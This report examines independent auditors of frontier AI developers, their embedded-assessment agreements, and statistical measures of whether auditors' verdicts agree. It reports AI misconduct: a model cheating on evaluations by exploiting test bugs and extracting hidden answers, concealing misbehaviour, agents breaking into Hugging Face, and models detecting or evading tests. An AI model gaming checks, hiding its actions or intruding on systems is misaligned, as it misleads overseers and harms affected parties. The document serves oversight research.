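# Independent Auditors of Frontier AI Developers: Whether Their Verdicts Agree and How a Common Standard Could Align Them

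## Who audits frontier AI developers and what their verdicts can do

Independent auditors of frontier AI developers are outside bodies that examine a developer's safety by judging its models, practices or incidents. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of the auditors call themselves evaluators or assessors, but this report uses "auditor" for all of them. Small research organisations do much of the work, alongside a few companies and government institutes.

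An auditor takes measurements and then reaches a verdict, which is a conclusion on a stated question. Two auditors could record the same score for a model on a test of hacking skill and still reach opposite verdicts on whether the model is safe to release, because the score does not determine how much skill is too much. A pass criterion is a rule that sets that limit. An operating standard instead covers how to carry out the audit: how independent the auditor must be, what it needs to see, and what it has to disclose.

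Auditors do not impose sanctions on developers for their conduct. They cannot order a developer to halt a training run, withdraw a model or pay a fine. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that at the end of September 2026 no law required developers to admit outside evaluators; the European Union's AI Act recommends them but does not require them. The power to impose sanctions belongs to customers, insurers, investors, employees, public purchasers and prosecutors. For instance, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

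### A model, a company's practices, an incident

An audit of a model examines what the model can do or tends to do. In June 2026, the Californian non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) published an audit of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR ran its own suite of software tasks to estimate how long a task the model could complete, and cautioned that the estimate depended heavily on METR's analytical choices. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

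An audit of practices examines how a company reasons and behaves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the section of Anthropic's own risk report on the dangers of handing AI research over to AI systems. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The risk report relies on non-public evidence, including in-house test suites, so readers have to trust METR on many points.

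Then there are incidents. In July 2026 autonomous agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The records were so voluminous that the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they themselves rated well below a human researcher's; Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read its criticism with some care, but these admissions come from the investigators.)

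A clean result on one of these objects is weak evidence about the others. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm inside the company long before the public can use it. Much of the risk also depends on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Even conclusions about the model itself are uncertain, since Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test setting.

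### The auditors at work in late 2026

METR does the widest range of work among the non-profits. It tests models, reviews companies' risk reports and investigates incidents. In July 2026 it also set out the access outsiders would need to investigate a misbehaving AI agent. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Critics still question its independence, chiefly because of its personal ties to Anthropic.

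Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* reports that Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol too, and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Apollo also offers a monitoring tool. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies model behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and builds software for analysing what AI agents do. Redwood Research works on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone misuse biology.

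Among the companies, Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Anthropic pays Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test models. Irregular, a security firm, runs cyber tests for developers. An auditor can itself be a hazard. According to ITPro, misconfigurations by Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

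Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The most prominent are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both originally called "AI Safety Institutes". In its 2025 answers to a questionnaire, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed both under their old name as outside testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs. It said that third-party assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates. Neither institute licenses models, so a bad result from either is no more binding on a developer than one from a non-profit.

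The developer sets the timetable, regardless of who pays. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got only four, NPR found in SecureBio's own disclosure. The disclosure follows an operating standard called AEF-1, under which at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the time it had. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, put the usual notice at 10 to 14 days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power, saying they have all of it and can almost dictate terms.

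### From pledges to agreements

Outside testing began informally. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement of METR's position, describes pilot procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but adds that METR had no formal arrangements with any of them and no commitments from them to provide access. The statement was partly an attempt to correct the impression that METR had these. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* still described third-party assessment as evaluating models to confirm a developer's safety claims or add evidence to them.

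That changed within about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and in it he pledged to let independent observers work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of bodies, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports.

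An auditor of this kind is an embedded assessor, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems, records or employees. GovAI, a British research institute, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* nine days after Amodei's essay. The paper argues that such access reveals risks that tests through an external interface miss, because those risks depend on how a company uses and governs its models internally. GovAI recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

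Anthropic moved first, naming Accenture as its embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's Faculty staff would test models and safeguards and try to provoke misbehaviour (red-teaming). ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, though Anthropic conceded that in the long run the money ought to come from pooled or government sources. On the same day, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". One difficulty, NPR pointed out, was that Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools in companies.

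On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, makes plain. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

1. technical and operational controls, including monitoring of what models can do and whether they break into systems;
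2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing from outside;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from both and sees to repairs.

The Accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The companies commit to meeting regularly and developing standards, but in the meantime each can hire a different auditor and ask it a different question. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

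In October Anthropic went much further and gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, and likened the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's authority, since METR has no regulatory powers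 and can only publish its findings.

Only METR has terms in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

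### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms below come from that post, much of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter thezvi, and from material the assessors and the press published alongside it. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some stage of its training. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

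| Assessor | What it is to judge | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| Goodfire | What the insides of models show during training, for debugging and alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |
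| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction of confidential material |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Selected models, evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only |

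Apollo has the largest stated team, with six people working for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will test four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can report what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

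Transluce published the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to do the assessment. They take no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment. They may ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will report its requests and any refusals. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish anything about the results. Outsiders would most want to read those results, because the Hugging Face incident arose well before release. A longer assessment, of about eight weeks, is to follow in early 2027.

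METR can choose its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems depends on whether METR and OpenAI agree on its scope. Goodfire's work looks least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Mowshowitz, in thezvi, thought the arrangement resembled contract work. He also repeated a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

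Critics immediately objected that none of this is employee-like access. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, observed that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that nobody could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before OpenAI fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back. Korbak and two other dismissed safety researchers have an obvious grievance, but Transluce, one of the assessors, likewise wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

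Mowshowitz made a different complaint, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That seems right. Transluce comes closest, since testing is a safety practice, but it will judge the quality of the tests, not whether OpenAI kept its commitments. Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for timely safety claims. OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, but this does not explain the narrow access, because METR had been working inside Anthropic on broader terms since the month before, also without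 a standard.

### Different questions

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three functions that an outside assessment can serve. The Forum is an association of frontier developers, the companies being assessed, so its scheme reflects the kinds of assessment that developers find worth requesting. It leaves out regulatory compliance.

*Confirmation* checks the developer's own work. The assessor may repeat the developer's tests, which is most useful when a result falls just short of a danger threshold. The assessor may also review the method, for instance by asking whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to build a weapon or only familiarity with microbiology, or trace the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report and Transluce's assignment at OpenAI are both confirmation.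 *Robustness* work examines a safety claim using methods the assessor chooses, which may include attacks on the safeguards. Apollo's tests for subversion and METR's search through the training run are examples. *Supplementation* gives the developer expertise or extra labour in a specialised field and is less concerned with judging claims. Goodfire's work is mostly supplementation.

The meaning of a disagreement depends on the assessor's function. If an assessor repeats a developer's test and gets a different number, either someone made an error or the test is unstable. If an assessor tests the same claim with a new method and the claim fails, either the claim is false or one of the methods is poor, and finding out which takes further work. Supplementation may produce no verdict that others could agree or disagree with. The Forum adds that assessors design their studies differently because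 they lack technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare.

All of those comparisons set one auditor against the developer. Comparing two auditors requires that both answer the same question about the same object, and OpenAI's agreements contain no such pair. If Apollo found no sign that training rewarded subversion, while Transluce found OpenAI's alignment evaluations weak, both could be right, since a well-behaved model can have poor tests. If all four assessors were satisfied, each would have cleared OpenAI on a separate matter, so every conclusion would still rest on a single auditor. One auditor's findings could still be relevant to another's. For example, if METR found a model sabotaging its monitors during training, that would be evidence against Apollo's claims, provided that Apollo's agreed models and dates covered the same run.

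The summer's audits of GPT-5.6 Sol also measured different things. METR estimated how long a task the model could complete, and Apollo looked for scheming, so neither result could have confirmed or refuted the other, even though both concerned the same model and appeared within two weeks of each other. METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't allow a comparison of the two companies either, because its remit is broad at one and limited to a single training run at the other.

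So we learn very little from the number of auditors unless we know what each was asked. This still leaves open whether auditors who take up the same question give the same answer, and whether anything happens to a developer when they agree that it has acted dangerously.

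## What it means for two auditors to agree

Two auditors agree when they give the same verdict on the same question about the same object. Comparing their verdicts is informative only if they also judged the object at about the same time and had comparable evidence. The question should be specific, such as whether the safeguards on a particular release, as it stood on 1 June, stop a novice from getting usable instructions for a nerve agent. "Is OpenAI safe?" is too vague for a useful comparison.

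If one of these conditions fails, a difference between two verdicts may not be a disagreement. For example, if one auditor fails a model in May, the developer repairs the safeguards, and a second auditor passes it in July, both may be right. Two verdicts might also differ because the developer let one auditor read the model's chain of thought and showed the other only its final answers. Two auditors never have identical evidence, since each runs its own tests, but their evidence is comparable enough if neither lacked something that would probably have changed its verdict.

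### Measurements, verdicts and remedies

Auditors can agree on what they measured, on the verdict, or on what the developer should do, and they can agree on any one of these without agreeing on the others. Suppose two auditors each make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous biological advice out of a model, and each succeeds 12 times. They agree on the measurement, but auditor A allows up to 20 successes for a pass and auditor B allows up to five, so A passes the safeguards and B fails them.

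Now suppose B persuades A to adopt the stricter limit. They share a verdict, but B wants the developer to hold the model back, while A would release it to vetted customers during the repairs. Perhaps B expects the repairs to take longer, or puts less value on early access. Two auditors could also agree only on the remedy. One might think the safeguards failed and the other that the tests were too weak to show whether they did, yet both might ask for a month's delay.

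Two auditors could accept the same facts from METR's audit of GPT-5.6 Sol and reach verdicts that seem opposed. The model cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use. METR called this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, because a company that notices and reports overt misbehaviour would probably notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. Another auditor could conclude from the same incidents that nobody should run the model unsupervised. The two conclusions are compatible, since one is about OpenAI's monitoring and the other is about the model, but a reader who saw only "reassuring" and "alarming" would think the auditors disagreed. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection, so auditors could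 also disagree about whether a lower rate of misbehaviour is good news.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to measure agreement between two auditors is to count how often their verdicts match. Suppose they judge the same 50 safety claims:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 35 | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 35 of the 50 claims, or 70%. But two auditors who pass most things will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

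κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each auditor gave verdicts at random but kept its own pass rate. A passes 80% of claims and B passes 70%, so by chance both would pass a claim 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. Pₑ is therefore 62%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.21, or about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

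Even that is uncertain with so few claims. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) points out that raters have shown agreement better than chance only if the whole interval lies above zero. This interval includes zero, so these two auditors have not shown better-than-chance agreement.

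Raw agreement misleads most when nearly everything passes. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) shows this with tables of 100 cases. In one, the raters agree on 85 cases, split about evenly between yes and no, and kappa is 0.70. In another, they also agree on 85, but 80 of those are joint yeses, and kappa drops to 0.32. In the most extreme table, both raters say yes to 90 cases, and each says no to five that the other accepted. Two auditors with these results would never have failed the same claim, and although they would agree 90% of the time, their kappa would be −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

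Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh here. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues that two raters may say yes to most cases because they correctly recognise that most cases are yeses, and that kappa cannot credit them for that expertise. The assumption of a rater who always guesses is also unrealistic. The objection has some force for AI, since a developer that checks its claims before showing them to an auditor will mostly present true ones.

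Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which is less sensitive to lopsided totals, and they also examine Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. On the 50 safety claims above, AC1 is 0.52 and the B-statistic is 0.60, against 0.21 for kappa. Both alternatives have a serious drawback for safety audits, though. Customers and insurers mostly need to know whether auditors agree about failures, but both indices come out at about 0.9 in the table where the raters never say no to the same case, which in an audit would mean never failing the same claim.

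A better solution, which Shankar and Bangdiwala attribute to Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to report agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. The two figures are easier to interpret than any single index. In the worked example, the auditors issued 75 passes between them, and the other auditor matched 60 of those (80%). They issued 25 fails, and the other auditor matched only 10 (40%).

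### More auditors and finer grades

Kappa in its basic form handles two raters who sort everything into unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, graded scales and gaps in the data. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if verdicts were unrelated to the claims. In the example, the auditors disagree on 15 of 50 claims, so Dₒ is 0.30. Dₑ is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool of 100 (75 passes and 25 fails) differ, which is 0.379. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.379, or 0.21, almost the same as kappa.

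When auditors rate a risk from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), basic kappa treats "low" against "moderate" as just as bad as "low" against "critical", but alpha weighs each disagreement by its size. If the steps are equal, it squares the difference, so a one-step disagreement counts 1 and a three-step disagreement counts 9. In a case study by Zapf and colleagues, four senior pathologists examined the same 50 breast cancer biopsies. They agreed 96% of the time on a sample's oestrogen-receptor group, but only 10% of the time on the rate at which its cells were multiplying. This is presumably partly because a rate can take many values, so near misses are common, and a count of exact matches treats them all as disagreements.

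Auditors seldom judge all the same claims, so a measure of their agreement has to handle missing verdicts. When Zapf and colleagues randomly deleted half of the ratings from simulated data, alpha hardly changed, while Fleiss' K, another measure for several raters, was off by more than 20%. But verdicts in AI auditing are not missing at random, because developers decide what each auditor sees and might well withhold the items on which auditors would disagree. Alpha also requires at least two verdicts on the same item. OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded assessors give each a different question, so alpha is undefined for that group.

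According to *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024), an alpha of 0.80 or more is conventionally considered satisfactory, and one from 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions. An alpha below 0.67 means that the raters are applying the scheme inconsistently or that the scheme is flawed. Zapf and colleagues warn against fixed cut-offs like these because the coefficients depend on how common each category is. An alpha of 0.5 among auditors whose clients nearly always pass may reflect more skill than an alpha of 0.6 among auditors who see an even mix of passes and failures.

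Alpha also doesn't distinguish systematic bias from random effects, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes. Its value could be similar for a pair in which one auditor is always one grade stricter than the other and a pair in which one auditor errs in both directions. Agreeing on a pass criterion could fix the first pair's problem, but the second pair needs better tests.

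### Where divergence comes from

The most thorough account of why raters diverge comes from research on company sustainability ratings, which cover environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies, using data from 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Alpha for all six was 0.55. A company in one agency's top tenth could be rated below average by another, so an investor would struggle to tell a leader from a mediocre performer.

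The agencies used 709 indicators between them, and Berg and colleagues sorted these into 64 shared categories such as water, lobbying and product safety, leaving aside indicators that only one agency used. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. This reproduced the agencies' actual ratings well, explaining between 79% and 99% of the variation. With each rating written as a weighted sum of category scores, the difference between two agencies splits into:

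- *scope*, the contribution of categories that only one of the two agencies covers;
- *measurement*, the difference in their scores on categories that both cover, with the same weights applied to each agency;
- *weight*, the remainder, which comes from giving the same categories different importance.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%, so the agencies mostly differed about the facts. This was true even of facts that anyone could look up. The correlation between their scores was only 0.59 on whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated.

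The exact shares depend on the method. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had none in common and all of the divergence would have counted as scope. An alternative calculation made scope as important as measurement, though weight stayed minor in both versions.

Scope divergence in AI auditing arises when one auditor's idea of safety includes something that another's leaves out. One auditor might judge a model on biological and cyber risks, while another might also consider the security of the company's own computers. Asking both auditors a narrower question removes this divergence, but their verdicts then cover less.

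Measurement divergence arises when auditors measure the same property in different ways. Two auditors testing a model's hacking skill may use different tasks, allow different numbers of attempts, or give the model different tools. Divergence can arise even when both use the same test. OpenAI reported scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified using 477 of its 500 tasks, while Anthropic usually ran all 500 and changed the number of trials from one release to the next, so their published scores were never strictly comparable.

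Weight divergence arises when auditors have the same findings but combine them differently. One might think a small rise in biological risk outweighs a large improvement in honesty. The 6% figure probably understates how much weights matter for AI. A sustainability rating adds up dozens of scores, so no single weight matters very much. But a safety verdict may depend on one severe finding, and auditors who disagree about whether that finding is decisive will reach opposite verdicts.

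Berg and colleagues consider differences in scope and weight legitimate because investors care about different things. Differences in measurement are a problem if ratings should rest on observable facts. The same distinction is useful for AI. People can reasonably disagree about how much biological risk to accept in return for faster medical research, but if two auditors disagree about whether a given safeguard blocked a given attack, at least one is wrong.

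AI auditors' verdicts can diverge for two further reasons, the first of which is differences in access. An auditor who can't see a company's training records can't assess what they contain, and may have to judge the rest on weaker evidence. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared 186 reports that developers issued on release with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but only developers could report with authority on where their data came from, what their models cost and who moderated the content. The study concerns social impacts and left out evaluations by METR and Apollo, so it bears only indirectly on audits of catastrophic risk, where auditors face the same obstacle.

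Auditors also differ in how they treat missing evidence. S&P Global, one of the sustainability raters, told Berg and colleagues that some raters don't let a company score well on an indicator if it leaves the corresponding question unanswered. Likewise, one AI auditor could treat a refused request as a failure while another treats it as an unknown. If a developer denied both of them the same records, they would then reach different verdicts for reasons unrelated to the model.

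Auditors' results can also differ because they tested different versions of a model. A public name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" can refer to several versions. METR received the final version and a "railfree" one that presumably lacked the usual restraints. A dangerous answer from the railfree version is evidence of what the model can do, while a refusal from the final version is evidence of how the customer's product behaves. If one auditor tested each version, they could get sharply different results without disagreeing. Auditors therefore need to state which version they tested, with what safeguards and on what dates.

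Rigobon and his co-authors also found that an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that agencies assign analysts to companies instead of to topics, so an analyst's general opinion of a company affects all of its scores. Embedded assessors are at similar risk because they spend months inside one developer. Averaging several auditors' scores would reduce random error but might not remove this kind of bias.

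### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

All of these sources of divergence involve at least two auditors, but one auditor testing one model can also get very different numbers. METR usually measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. To estimate this, METR runs the model on software tasks that take skilled people from minutes to about a day, records how often it succeeds at each, and calculates the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate falls to 50%.

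GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested on the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

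| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and the upper limit for the middle one is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and such tasks were already scarce. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

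The scoring rule also changes how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

If three auditors had received METR's records and each had chosen a different rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated, they would all have said that they were estimating the same model's time horizon, on the same date and from the same evidence. In the terms used for sustainability ratings, this would be pure measurement divergence. Yet the rules also measure slightly different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how much work the model will do without cheating, and may underrate a model that could have solved a task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting cheating as success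 measures how often the model gets past the checker. That is weak evidence of whether it can do the work, though someone worried about losing control of AI systems might care about that skill for its own sake. Discarding the attempts makes sense only if the remaining ones are a fair sample, and they aren't if the model cheats most on the tasks it finds hardest.

A shared operating standard could require all three auditors to count cheating as failure. They would then all report 11.3 hours, but the figure would be no more reliable than before. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, including the one from its own standard rule.

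METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based this verdict on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Two auditors who estimated time horizons of 11 and 270 hours could therefore have agreed on the verdict if they gave more weight to this other evidence. But if a second auditor had reached the same verdict from the same OpenAI scores, its agreement would have added little support, because a flaw in those scores would have misled both.

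### Agreement and accuracy

Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often call a rater's agreement with another rater *reliability*, and agreement with a known right answer *validity*. Auditors of frontier AI can measure their reliability but seldom their validity. What happens to a patient may confirm or refute a pathologist's diagnosis. But if an auditor says that a model won't sabotage its developer, a year without sabotage is only weak confirmation, because the circumstances that would lead the model to do it may not have arisen.

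Disagreement limits how accurate two auditors can be on average. The two auditors above gave opposite verdicts on 15 of 50 claims. If each claim is either true or false, one auditor was wrong on each of those 15, so at least 15 of their 100 verdicts were wrong and their average accuracy is at most 85%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because auditors who agree on all 50 claims could still be right on anywhere from 0% to 100% of them.

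Good auditors should disagree sometimes. If two auditors are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 64% of claims and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If they agreed on 95% while each was right only 80% of the time, most of their mistakes would have to be on the same claims.

It would therefore be a mistake to try to eliminate every disagreement between auditors. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising sustainability ratings because that would fix an imperfect measure in place, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. They also argue that the conflicting scores contain useful information, especially about stock returns. But *Aggregate Confusion* points out that companies that get mixed signals from raters have less reason to improve, and may try to please one rater while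 neglecting the rest. An AI developer with one favourable verdict and one damning one could do the same.

Disagreement is informative when someone can trace it to a cause. If one auditor failed the developer because of monitoring records that the other didn't see, the second auditor knows what to ask for. If the auditors used different pass criteria, readers can choose the criteria that suit them. METR's three figures are more useful together than any one of them alone, because the gap between them shows how much the model cheats and how little the test can establish at that level of ability. No one can trace a disagreement to its cause if auditors publish only a verdict or if a developer redacts the method.

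Some disagreement between auditors is random. An auditor can check for this by repeating its own audits with new runs of the model and staff who haven't seen the first results. If its repeat verdicts differ from its original ones about as often as they differ from another auditor's, the two auditors may have no real dispute, and the remedy is more runs or a better test.

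## How far auditors of the same AI developer agree in practice

There is little public evidence on whether auditors agree with each other, and much of it compares an auditor's conclusions with those of the developer it audited. Outside auditors who judged the same company have mostly worked as one team, tested different versions of a model or asked different questions. The most informative case is METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, because METR and Anthropic estimated the same quantity and compared it with the same limit.

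### METR and Anthropic on the speed of AI research

Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better successor.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Anthropic updated the threshold in its August *Risk Report* (2026) and said its models had not reached it.

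METR's staff examined the question from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and internal surveys. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. They published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Anthropic had already published similar figures in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. The figure in the card for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports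 that METR attributed the gap to newer unreleased models that it had included. So METR and Anthropic did not really disagree here, because METR had more recent data.

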